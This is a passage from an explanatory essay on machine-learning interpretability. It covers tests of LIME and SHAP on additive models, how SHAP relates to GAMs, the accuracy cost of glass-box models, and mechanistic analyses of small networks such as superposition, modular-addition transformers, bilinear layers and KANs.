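Both 10 and 4 are correct, because the input adds 10 to the output, which is 4 more than it would add in an average case. A rejected applicant who asks "why me and not others?" probably wants the 4, while somebody checking the arithmetic wants the 10. A test that accepts only one of these numbers will mark any method that gives the other as wrong.

### Explainers tested on models with known answers

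Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, accounted for this difference. They generated 2,000 formulas, each a sum of terms such as x1, e^x4 or log(x1·x4), and let several post hoc methods query them without seeing the formulas. Because each formula is a sum, the correct contribution of every term is known. For SHAP, they added the average contribution back before comparing, which turns 4 into 10 in the example above.

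Terms that involve several inputs need special handling because the methods give each input its own score. If a formula has a joint term for two inputs, the test adds the two scores and compares the sum with the joint term. This is lenient, since a method can divide the credit between the two inputs in any way without affecting the result. Even so, every method made larger errors on formulas with more inputs, more joint terms, or more inputs in each joint term. SHAP was the most accurate. LIME produced no explanation for a substantial share of the formulas, mostly the harder ones, so its average error looks better than it should.

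Carmichael and Scheirer then trained additive models on real data, some of them GAMs with smooth curves and others sums of small neural networks. The table gives the cosine distance between the explanation and the correct contributions, which is 0 if the two agree in their proportions and 1 if they are unrelated. MAPLE, like LIME, fits a linear model around each case.

| Data | Model | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP |
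|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Sum of networks | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | Sum of networks | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 |
| FICO credit data | GAM | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 |
| FICO credit data | Sum of networks | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Image network | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 |

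SHAP was almost perfect on the models for tabular data, while LIME's scores for the FICO GAM were almost unrelated to the GAM's curves. But part of LIME's error may come from the comparison. LIME reports slopes, and the researchers multiplied each slope by the input's value to get a contribution. For a curve such as x², this gives the wrong answer even when LIME's slope is perfect. At x = 3 the curve contributes 9, but its slope is 6, and 6 × 3 = 18. The tangent line there is 6x − 9, and the multiplication leaves out the −9, which is included in LIME's constant. LIME was built to describe how the output changes near one case, so it would be fairer to test it on that.

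Another of the study's results supports Rudin more directly. An explainer's scores add up to a prediction of the model's output, so each explainer can be graded on the accuracy of that prediction and on whether it credits the right inputs. The rank correlation between the two grades was 1 for the sum of networks on the COMPAS data but only 0.2 for the GAM on the FICO data. An explanation can therefore closely match a model's outputs while being wrong about how the model computed them, as Rudin says of ProPublica's linear model.

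Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, ran a similar test on 40 public datasets, half for predicting numbers and half for predicting classes. They compared how LIME and SHAP rank the inputs with the ranking by each input's weight times its value, ignoring signs. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. For linear regression, the average correlation was 0.885 for LIME and 0.92 for SHAP. For logistic regression, the averages were 0.258 and 0.212. They conclude that the methods often fail on logistic models.

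This is puzzling, because they asked the methods to explain the log odds, which in a logistic model are a weighted sum, just like the output of a linear regression. The published figures for individual datasets suggest another cause, which is categorical inputs such as occupation. LIME averages 0.84 and SHAP 0.68 on the six classification datasets that have only numerical inputs, but both average about 0.01 on the 14 that also have categorical ones.

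The researchers rescaled most numerical inputs to have an average of zero, which makes weight times value, the study's yardstick, the same as the SHAP formula. They also turned each category into a yes/no input, whose average is not zero, so the two measures can differ. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, includes an example. A logistic model has two yes/no inputs, each with a weight of 0.422. In the case to be explained, the first input is 1 and the second is 0, so weight times value is 0.422 for the first and 0 for the second. If each input is 1 half of the time, the SHAP values are 0.211 and −0.211, which makes the inputs equally important even though only the first matters by the yardstick. The SHAP values are still correct, because a 0 for the second input does lower the output compared with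 the average case.

So the low averages for logistic regression are probably due more to the yardstick than to SHAP. The yardstick doesn't fully explain them, since SHAP reached only 0.223 on a dataset of spam emails with 58 numerical inputs, where LIME reached 0.856. The results also depend on the measure of similarity. In the 2021 version, which covered 20 datasets, LIME did best when the researchers compared the sizes of the scores. When they compared ranks, the best method was one that shuffles an input's values and records the change in output. According to Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it*, the best measure for evaluating such explanations is still an open research problem.

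The tests also provide better evidence against a method than for it. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that a method that fails on simple additive models can't be expected to do well on black boxes, which is reasonable as long as the failure is real. But a method that passes may still fail on a black box, because the typical neural network has far more joint effects than any model in these tests.

### How Shapley values correspond to GAMs

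SHAP's near-perfect results in the table have a mathematical explanation. SHAP scores are a type of Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that if a model is a GAM without joint terms, each SHAP score equals the height of the corresponding curve, once the curves have been shifted to average zero. A user with SHAP scores for enough cases could therefore redraw every curve. They confirmed this with the standard software on a GAM trained on American travel data, where the scores lay almost exactly on the curve.

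The result holds even when the inputs are correlated, as long as SHAP fills in the unknown inputs with values drawn at random from other cases. Another version of SHAP fills them in with values typical of cases like the present one, and for that version the proof needs independent inputs. If two inputs are identical and the model uses only one of them, the second version splits the credit equally between them.

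Any model can be written as a sum if the sum may include joint terms for any number of inputs. Bordt and von Luxburg show that SHAP divides each joint term equally among its inputs:

score of input i = its own term + ½ of each pair term + ⅓ of each three-way term + …

In the earlier example, a model adds 4 points of risk for patients who have both of two diseases. If all four combinations of the diseases are equally common, the average risk is 1 point, and SHAP splits the pair term of the purified version (version C in the earlier table) between the two diseases, so the explanation no longer shows the interaction separately.

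| Patient | Risk | Difference from average | SHAP score, first disease | SHAP score, second disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 4 | 3 | 1 + ½ = 1.5 | 1 + ½ = 1.5 |
| First only | 0 | −1 | 1 − ½ = 0.5 | −1 − ½ = −1.5 |
| Second only | 0 | −1 | −1 − ½ = −1.5 | 1 − ½ = 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 | −1 + ½ = −0.5 | −1 + ½ = −0.5 |

The first disease gets a score of 1.5 in one patient and 0.5 in another, although both patients have it. This is why plots of SHAP scores against an input often show scattered points instead of a curve.

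A second model starts at −2 and adds 3 for each disease. It has the same average, and a patient with both diseases gets the same risk of 4 and the same scores of 1.5 and 1.5. But curing one disease would lower this patient's risk to 1 in the second model and to 0 in the first. A doctor can't tell from this patient's SHAP scores which model produced them. Bordt and von Luxburg add that an input can score zero while taking part in several joint effects that cancel out. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) makes the general point that no single additive explanation can perfectly describe a model with non-additive parts.

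A SHAP score also doesn't show how a small change in the input would affect the result. Suppose the curve for income jumps at 30,000 and is flat from there to 50,000. Borrowers who earn 30,100 and 50,000 have the same score for income, but a small pay cut would change only the first borrower's result.

Bordt and von Luxburg propose reporting the joint terms as well, to give a complete account of a model. A model with ten inputs can have 1,023 terms, and estimating them is also difficult. When they tried to recover a checkerboard pattern from samples of up to a million points, they could estimate it precisely with three inputs, but with seven they could only detect a joint effect.

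In these terms, a GAM is a model for which one curve per input is a complete explanation, and a black box needs many more terms. The difference between them is then partly one of degree, and post hoc scores are exact at one end of the scale. This weakens Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong, but it helps only where nobody needs it, since a reader with access to a GAM can look at the curves. (It could help an outsider who can query a secret model but not read it.)

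Additivity can't be the whole difference, though. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a nearest-neighbour classifier relied heavily on joint effects, but they still consider it interpretable because one can explain the procedure and show the stored cases behind a prediction.

### What a glass box costs in accuracy

If only models that hardly need explaining can be explained exactly, the case for black boxes depends on their being more accurate. A well-known chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, shows accuracy falling as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart has no units and isn't based on data, and calls the general trade-off a myth.

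*The Price of Interpretability* shows how to put numbers on such a chart. It finds the most accurate model allowed at each level of complexity, and defines the price of interpretability as the accuracy lost by requiring a simpler model. One of its examples predicts children's ages from height and weight, rescaled to have the same spread. The mean squared error is 2.04 with neither input and 0.25 with both. The published weights and the correlation of 0.9 between the inputs imply that the best model with height alone has an error of about 0.42. Leaving out weight therefore raises the error by about 0.17.

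Rudin would call this trade-off artificial, because anyone can lower a model's accuracy by removing parts of it. Her claim is instead about how the best black box compares with the best glass box that a skilled analyst can build for the same problem. She limits this claim mainly to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as tables of medical or financial records.

Rudin's best-known case is a 2018 competition held by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won the FICO Recognition Prize. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as explained black boxes on these data, and the organisers hadn't expected an interpretable model to be possible. She is reporting on her own team's entry and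 gives no accuracy figures, so the case is good evidence that people had given up on glass boxes too early, but weaker evidence of how often glass boxes would succeed.

Other comparisons also found little or no difference in performance. Rudin reports that the three-rule list for Broward County predicts arrests as accurately as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The pneumonia GA2M did slightly better than a random forest. Bordt and von Luxburg compared a GAM without joint terms with boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier on four datasets. The GAM did fairly well, but on the more complex datasets at least one model with joint effects was usually slightly more accurate.

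Much larger comparisons now exist, though they don't all answer Rudin's question. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, in more than 700,000 training runs. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression (a search for a formula that fits the data) were consistently the most accurate on the 137 datasets that involved predicting a number. On the other 79, which involved choosing between two classes, no stable ranking emerged, and the researchers couldn't reliably predict from a dataset's properties which method would do best.

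The study shows that accuracy depends on which glass box is used. A lender who predicts losses in dollars with plain linear regression, for example, may get less accurate predictions than an explainable boosting machine would give. The models that were sparse by design also took much longer to train, which the researchers call an "interpretability tax". But the study tests only glass boxes, so it doesn't show how much less accurate the best of them is than boosted trees. None of these comparisons include tabular foundation models, large networks trained in advance on many tables, so the claim that glass boxes lose no accuracy rests mainly on comparisons with older black boxes.

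For some problems, the claim is false for at least one kind of glass box. Suppose the outcome is yes when an odd number of three signs is present, and all combinations are equally common. Knowing only one or two of the signs doesn't help predict the outcome. A GAM with pair terms would therefore have flat curves and flat pair terms, and would predict no better than chance. A tree with eight leaves would be right every time. An analyst who tried only GAMs would wrongly conclude that the problem needed a black box.

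The claim is weakest for images, where Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains. A model that used only a few pixels couldn't plausibly classify photographs. Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy, but that would mean redesigning deep networks rather than replacing them with simple models.

Benchmarks on fixed datasets also leave out some advantages of simple models. In the New York project, Rudin says, the large improvements came from reading the models, finding errors in the data and retraining. A model with fewer inputs is also less exposed to data-entry errors. If each of COMPAS's 130 or so factors has a 1% chance of a typing error and the errors are independent, 73% of forms will contain at least one. With the five conditions on Rudin's index card, the figure is 5%. Two models with equal accuracy on clean data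 could therefore perform quite differently when used in a courthouse.

### Equally accurate models that give different reasons

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate glass boxes in many fields. Very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same dataset, so she suspects that there are often many models whose error is within a small margin of the lowest, which here make up the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, a simple model can probably approximate one of its members closely enough to be accurate too.

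A small invented dataset shows how this can work. A lender has records of 1,000 borrowers.

| Borrowers | Number | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment and had high debt | 300 | 240 |
| Missed a payment only | 50 | 25 |
| Had high debt only | 50 | 25 |
| Neither | 600 | 60 |

The rule "predict default after a missed payment" is wrong about 60 + 25 + 25 + 60 = 170 borrowers, so it is 83% accurate. No model that uses only these two inputs can be more accurate on these records, however many layers it has, because it must give everyone in the same row the same prediction. If a black box with fifty more inputs reached 84%, the one-line rule would still be in the Rashomon set with a margin of one percentage point.

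Rudin's argument is weakest where it says that a large Rashomon set "probably" contains a simple model, because a large set can contain none. For example, many differently trained networks classify photographs about equally well, but this doesn't make a sparse model of pixels accurate. Rudin presents the argument as a theory and says that if it holds, accurate interpretable models should turn up across many fields. The results on tabular data fit that prediction, but they could also arise because people who design tables tend to choose inputs that are informative on their own.

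A large Rashomon set also has a drawback, because similarly accurate models can give the same borrower different reasons or different decisions. In the lender's data, "predict default if debt is high" is wrong about 170 borrowers, the same number as the rule based on missed payments. A borrower who missed a payment and has high debt will be told that the missed payment was the reason under one rule and that the debt was the reason under the other. The 100 borrowers with only one of the two problems will get a loan under one rule but not the other. New data may not show which rule is better. If the two are equally good, one will typically make about ten more correct predictions than the other on the next 1,000 borrowers, purely by chance.

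Rudin regards this freedom as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. A lender might reasonably prefer the rule about missed payments because missed payments are easier to verify. But a lender could also pick whichever rule is easiest to defend in public. Black boxes have the same problem, but it is harder to notice because nobody can compare two of them and see that they use different reasons. With the one-line rules, a borrower who missed one payment and has little debt can see exactly why the lender refused her, but not that another equally simple and accurate rule would have approved her.

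## Laboratory analysis of small neural networks

A neural network with published weights and only one or two layers should be the easiest kind to understand, because neither secrecy nor depth is an obstacle. Researchers have trained many such networks and tried to work out from the weights how they compute their outputs, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They often choose tasks with known answers, such as simple arithmetic, so that any difficulty comes from the network rather than the problem.

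### What one hidden layer can compute

According to the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, such as all inputs between 0 and 1. If the layer can be as wide as necessary, the network can stay within any chosen error greater than zero over the whole region.

For example, five hidden units can approximate x² between 0 and 1. The units compute max(0, x), max(0, x − 0.2), max(0, x − 0.4), max(0, x − 0.6) and max(0, x − 0.8). With output weights of 0.2 for the first unit and 0.4 for each of the others, their weighted sum forms five connected line segments that stay within 0.01 of x². Fifty evenly spaced units reduce the largest error to 0.0001. The theorem doesn't establish how many units a function needs, or whether training would find the right weights.

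Suppose a deep network computes a continuous function that nobody understands. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer can compute almost the same function. That function would be just as hard to understand, and there might be millions of hidden units to read as well. Limiting the number of layers therefore doesn't limit what a reader may have to understand, unless the designer also limits the width.

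### Several features in one unit

The hidden unit in the alarm network meant "all clear", and each unit in the museum network meant "this corridor is unguarded". A reader can label units this way only if each one represents a single thing. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) investigated why many units in real networks respond to several unrelated things. They suggest that training makes a layer represent more features than it has units, which they call superposition. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a dog's snout in a photograph.

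Their toy network compresses a list of features into a narrow hidden layer, and its outputs are meant to reproduce the list. It computes the hidden values as h = Wx and the outputs as max(0, Wᵀh + b), where W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. In the smallest case, two features share one hidden unit, with weights of 1 and −1 and b set to zero. If each feature is present (1) or absent (0), the network gives these results.

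| Features (x1, x2) | Hidden unit, h = x1 − x2 | Outputs, max(0, h) and max(0, −h) | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 and 0 | Yes |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 and 0 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0 and 1 | Yes |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 and 0 | No |

The network could instead store only the first feature and always output the average for the second. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the average squared error is 2p² with superposition and p(1 − p) without it. Superposition therefore has the lower error when p is below one third. At p = 5%, the errors are 0.005 with superposition and 0.0475 without it.

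A linear network can't benefit in this way. Without the max(0, …) step, the first feature alone would produce outputs of 1 and −1, so each feature would always interfere with the other. Elhage and colleagues found that the linear version stores only as many features as it has dimensions. Adding one non-linear step was enough to produce superposition, so even a shallow network's units can have several meanings.

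They also trained networks to store five features in two hidden units. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

Neighboring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If each has length 1, the five features give the first hidden unit values of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Someone who sees 0.31 on that unit can't tell whether the second feature is present, or the fifth, or the first at 31% strength. If only one feature is present, the other hidden unit distinguishes these cases. But if the second and fifth are both present, the two units have values of 0.62 and 0, the same as for the first feature at 62% strength.

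Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results generalise to real networks. Superposition is easy to study in their toy model because they chose the features themselves. Researchers have no list of features for a trained language model, so they often search for them by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the hidden values. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) notes that questions remain about how far the results depend on the data and how the method behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

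Later work with the same toy model suggests that training also affects superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), toy networks with 1,000 features tended to represent each feature either almost fully or hardly at all, and represented frequent features better. Changing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, changed the amount of superposition. Two networks with the same layers and width can therefore differ in how many features share a unit. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives every feature the same importance and describes a partial form of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out.

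### A one-layer transformer that adds

Superposition makes single units hard to label, but researchers may still be able to work out what the units do together. In the best-known success, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition. This is arithmetic on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. Their clock had 113 numbers, which gives 12,769 possible pairs, and they trained the networks on 30% of them.

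The network was a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Transformers combine ordinary hidden layers with attention, which mixes information from different input positions in proportions that depend on the input. This one had a single attention layer with four parallel parts, followed by 512 hidden units. Its published dimensions imply about 226,000 parameters.

Anyone can predict what such a network will output by doing the sum, so people already understood its function in Räz's sense. But they lacked functional transparency in Creel's sense, because they didn't know which algorithm the network used.

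Nanda and colleagues found that it turns addition into rotation. On a 12-hour clock, with angles measured from 12, the number 10 is at 300° and the number 3 is at 90°. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are 0.5 and −0.87 for 10, and 0 and 1 for 3. Two trigonometric identities then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

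sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These values belong to an angle of 30°, or 1 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate c as cos(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.

On a single circle of 113 numbers, the correct answer would score only about 0.15% higher than its neighbours. The network therefore adds up scores from five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On one circle, consecutive numbers are 14 places apart, so an answer that is wrong by 8 sits next to the correct one and scores 0.998 out of 1. On the other four, consecutive numbers are 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart. If all five circles count equally, the same wrong answer scores only 1.4 out of 5.

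The researchers tested this account by changing the network. A simple formula using just one of the five frequencies closely matched 433 of the 512 hidden units, and replacing those units' values with the formula's raised the error by 3% without changing the accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the error, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. Blocking the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the hidden layer affects the scores raised the error to 5.27, above the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 numbers the same probability.

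These tests are more convincing than a comparison of outputs, because they show that the network depends on the parts the account describes. The account is incomplete, since 79 hidden units don't fit the formula well and the five cosine waves explain 95% of the variation in the scores. But removing the other frequencies from the scores improved the network's performance, so most of what the account leaves out of the scores seems to be noise.

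Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort", even though the network was tiny and the task had a one-line answer. They warn that larger models have more circuits and do much harder tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the work to other mathematical operations in the same type of transformer, and notes that the Fourier method is specific to modular addition.

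A reader could not have determined from the network's structure whether it was adding. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training pairs. The circuit for addition then formed gradually, and accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never switched from memorising to adding. The layers were the same throughout, so only the weights distinguished a table of memorised answers from a general method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) says researchers can still explain such algorithms better than they can explain how training leads to them.

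### Different algorithms for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that many don't use the method described above, which they call the Clock. In some of the networks, they fixed the attention so that it didn't depend on the input. One of these networks used another method, which they call the Pizza.

The Pizza method averages the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 add up to 1, which sits at 30°, and their average lies near the centre in the direction of half that angle, 15°. The average of 0 and 1 lies in the same direction but farther out, and the average of 5 and 8 lies on the same line on the other side of the centre. All pairs with the same sum share a line, so the network only has to identify the average's line. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices.

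The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values, and two ordinary hidden units can compute one, because |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). The Pizza's weakness is pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both averages fall exactly at the centre, so one circle cannot distinguish them. The network makes up for this by using several circles. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with six.

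Both methods give the highest score to the correct sum, so the researchers had to compare the sizes of the scores to tell them apart. When they isolated each of the Pizza network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the scores, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%. A researcher who tried only the Clock formula might have accepted it as a decent approximation, although the network doesn't use that method. The two-sign surrogate for the alarm could mislead people in the same way, but here even someone who had every weight could make the mistake.

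Architecture has some influence. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the attention from fixed to fully input-dependent, the networks that used circles switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. But only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on the validation data arranged the numbers in clear circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future study. So knowing that a network has one layer and makes no errors is not enough to know how it adds.

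The familiar arrangement was used by 9.95% of networks with two layers, 11.55% of those with three and 6.08% of those with four. Networks with one layer were roughly three to six times as likely to use it, which is some evidence in favour of shallow networks, but about two thirds of the one-layer networks didn't use it.

The title of *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that there is a common algorithm after all. Clock and Pizza both put the numbers on circles and favour the answer with the highest cosine. A description at that level would cover both, but it would omit the Pizza's difficulty with opposite numbers, which somebody would need to know about to predict its mistakes.

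### Turning an explanation into a proof

To judge whether an account of how a network works is good enough, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried using such accounts to prove how accurate a network is, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A correct account should shorten the proof, because the proof can skip cases that the account shows to be alike. Anything the account doesn't cover has to take its worst possible value in the proof, so a poor account leads to a weak guarantee of accuracy.

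Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, which had attention but no hidden layer of the usual kind, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of inputs. The researchers examined one network in detail and found that it gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the numbers are 10, 12, 3 and 9, the 12 gets about 90% of the attention, so the network outputs 12. Measurements on the other 150 networks agreed with this account.

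A proof that uses no understanding of the network consists of running it on all 16,777,216 possible inputs. To shorten this proof, Gross and colleagues showed that if a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of them. They then tried shorter proofs that rely on more of the account, making 102 proof strategies in all. The table gives some of the results, with average guarantees and amounts of computation rounded to powers of two. The last column gives the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct.

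| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion | 1.07 billion |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million | 16,384 |
| Avoid checking every set of three | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,192 |
| The same, without a trick based on the account | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,192 |

The guarantees are lower limits on accuracy. The 70.2% in the third row means the researchers understood the networks well enough to rule out anything worse with a short proof, so the networks may be wrong less than 30% of the time. The method in the last two rows relies on the finding that some parts of the network barely vary with certain inputs. Using this finding doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation, which is good evidence that it is true of the networks and useful for predicting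 them. The proofs also gave tighter guarantees for networks that more closely fit the researchers' account of how they work.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for judging both the accuracy and the simplicity of explanations. They are a stricter test than the replacements Nanda and colleagues made, because a proof covers the worst case and not just the average. The proofs are short for a computer, but at five seconds per operation, a person would need 121 days to check the two-million-step proof by hand. A person can instead learn the argument behind the calculation, but Gross and colleagues admit that their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

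Gross and colleagues' biggest obstacle was noise, the small errors introduced by approximating several of the network's weight tables separately. Because a proof has to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way, the resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across a network's layers. If they are right, every extra layer makes proofs harder. That would be a more practical reason to prefer shallow networks than Barceló and colleagues' theorem, which only distinguishes between depths as far apart as 6 and 36 layers.

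The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, has since published *AlgZoo*, a collection of even smaller networks, as a challenge to the field. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on algorithmic tasks. According to a summary of the release in 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*, the largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues say they fully reverse engineered the modular addition network, which has 226,000. The post on *AlgZoo* mentions the earlier work on modular addition but says the field is not close to full understanding in its sense of the term, so the two groups evidently mean different things by "fully". On the stricter view, even the people who made a network may not fully understand it when it has fewer parameters than a lender's linear model.

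### Layers designed to be easier to read

Ordinary hidden layers are hard to analyse even in tiny networks, so some researchers have changed the layers. One design is the bilinear unit, which only multiplies two weighted sums. For instance, a unit that multiplies x1 + x2 by x1 − x2 outputs x1² − x2². Sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, are another attempt to make networks easier to analyse.

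Each output of a bilinear layer without constants is a weighted sum of squares and products of pairs of inputs, whatever the layer's weights. With ten inputs, there are 10 squares and 45 pairs, so 55 numbers are enough to describe each output fully, even if the layer has a thousand hidden units. Because its outputs are always quadratic, one such layer can't approximate every continuous function, however wide it is. Unlike a limit on the number of ordinary layers, this restriction limits what a reader may have to understand.

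A second bilinear layer multiplies the products again, so each output can contain 715 different terms. A third layer increases this to up to 24,310. A single layer can also have too many terms to read if it has many inputs. For example, a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 inputs, which gives 307,720 terms per output.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, rewrite each output of a bilinear layer as a list of squared weighted sums, ordered by size. For example, 2·x1·x2 becomes ½(x1 + x2)² − ½(x1 − x2)². If the first few squares account for most of the output, a reader can ignore the others. They report that the first few did so in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling, and that the patterns were interpretable. They also say that bilinear layers perform competitively with ordinary ones.

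This approach has an important advantage over sparse autoencoders because it needs no data, only the weights. But the layer's form doesn't guarantee that a few squares will be enough, or that they will mean anything to a person. *Weight-based Decomposition* found that weight decay and adding noise during training made the features qualitatively more interpretable, so the readable patterns depend on training as well as on the bilinear form.

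Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, or KANs, take a different approach. They get their name from a theorem about continuous functions of several inputs, which *An Interpretable AI Framework to Disentangle Self-Interacting and Cold Dark Matter* (2025) gives as

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) )

Here p runs from 1 to n and q from 1 to 2n + 1. Each φ is a curve for one input, and each Φ is a curve applied to a sum of such curves. A function of ten inputs therefore needs at most 210 inner curves and 21 outer ones. KANs learn the curves during training and can stack more than two layers of them. A GAM without joint terms is a special case, with one inner curve per input and one outer curve.

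Supporters say that KANs are easier to interpret because people can plot every curve, an argument made in *Input Convex Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (2025). This works well in small cases. A KAN can multiply two positive numbers by using x1·x2 = exp(log x1 + log x2), and a reader who recognises two logarithms and an exponential will see what it does. But the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem covers every continuous function on a bounded region, so, like universal approximation, it doesn't exclude functions that might be hard to understand. It also guarantees only that the curves are continuous, so they could be far too irregular to interpret. And the input to a curve in a later layer is a sum of other curves, rather than a labelled quantity such as age.

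Plotting the curves is a less practical way to understand a larger network. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves (2026) trained a six-layer language model of about ten million parameters with KAN layers in place of the usual hidden ones. He could reconstruct all 884,736 of its curves, so in that sense the KAN layers were fully visible. But 87.8% of the curves counted as non-linear and only 0.4% were inactive. Looking at each curve for five seconds would take 51 days without a break, and the reader would still have to work out what the curves do in combination.

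Alves could remove the least active 20–25% of the curves with a negligible increase in error. This simplification is useful, but it leaves more than 660,000 curves, and he found that an ordinary network could lose a comparable share of its hidden units. The KANs also had no consistent advantage over strong ordinary networks on two standard language benchmarks. Alves rightly separates the claim that KANs are readable from the claim that they are good replacements for ordinary layers. His results suggest that being able to plot every part of a model helps much less when there are hundreds of thousands of parts.

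### Reading a model or explaining it afterwards

When researchers work out a network's algorithm from its weights, they seem to be giving a post hoc explanation of a black box rather than reading a glass box. Nanda and colleagues call their own work post hoc, and they did need a separate investigation after training to produce their explanation. Unlike LIME, though, their explanation describes the network's own parts, and other people can test it by changing those parts.

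One can also argue that the network is a glass box. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* allows a model to count as one if experts can understand it directly after some work. By that definition, the modular addition network changed from a black box to a glass box when Nanda and colleagues finished their analysis, even though its weights stayed the same. This is a reasonable way to describe what people know about a particular network, but it is less useful for describing a type of network, since any network would qualify once someone explained it.

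The label matters most to someone choosing an architecture before training. A lender who chooses a linear model with five meaningful inputs knows in advance that there will be five weights to read. With a one-layer transformer, the lender can't know which algorithm training will produce, or whether anyone will be able to identify it. The lender faces the same problem whenever it retrains the model on new data. The account of the largest-number networks held for all 151, but someone who assumed that every modular addition network used the Clock would often have been wrong.

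A successful analysis might also make the network unnecessary, as Rudin says of perfect surrogates. If researchers recovered a short formula from a lender's network, the lender could use the formula instead, and borrowers could read it. But a formula that explained 95% of the variation in the scores, like the one for modular addition, would still score some applicants differently from the network. For modular addition, we can check which result is right by doing the sum. The lender would have no such check, and would have to decide whether the network's scores for those applicants reflected something real about them or only noise.

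## Tests of larger networks built to be readable

Some designers force part of a deep network into a form that people can read, such as a list of named concepts or a set of example pictures, instead of analysing an ordinary network after training. Rudin supports this approach for images. Its value depends on whether the readable part accurately reflects what the rest of the network is doing.

### Named concepts between the image and the label

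In a concept bottleneck model, a deep network, the encoder, scores the input on concepts that people have chosen, and a simpler model predicts the label from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues used this design to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs, and to identify birds from features such as wing colour.

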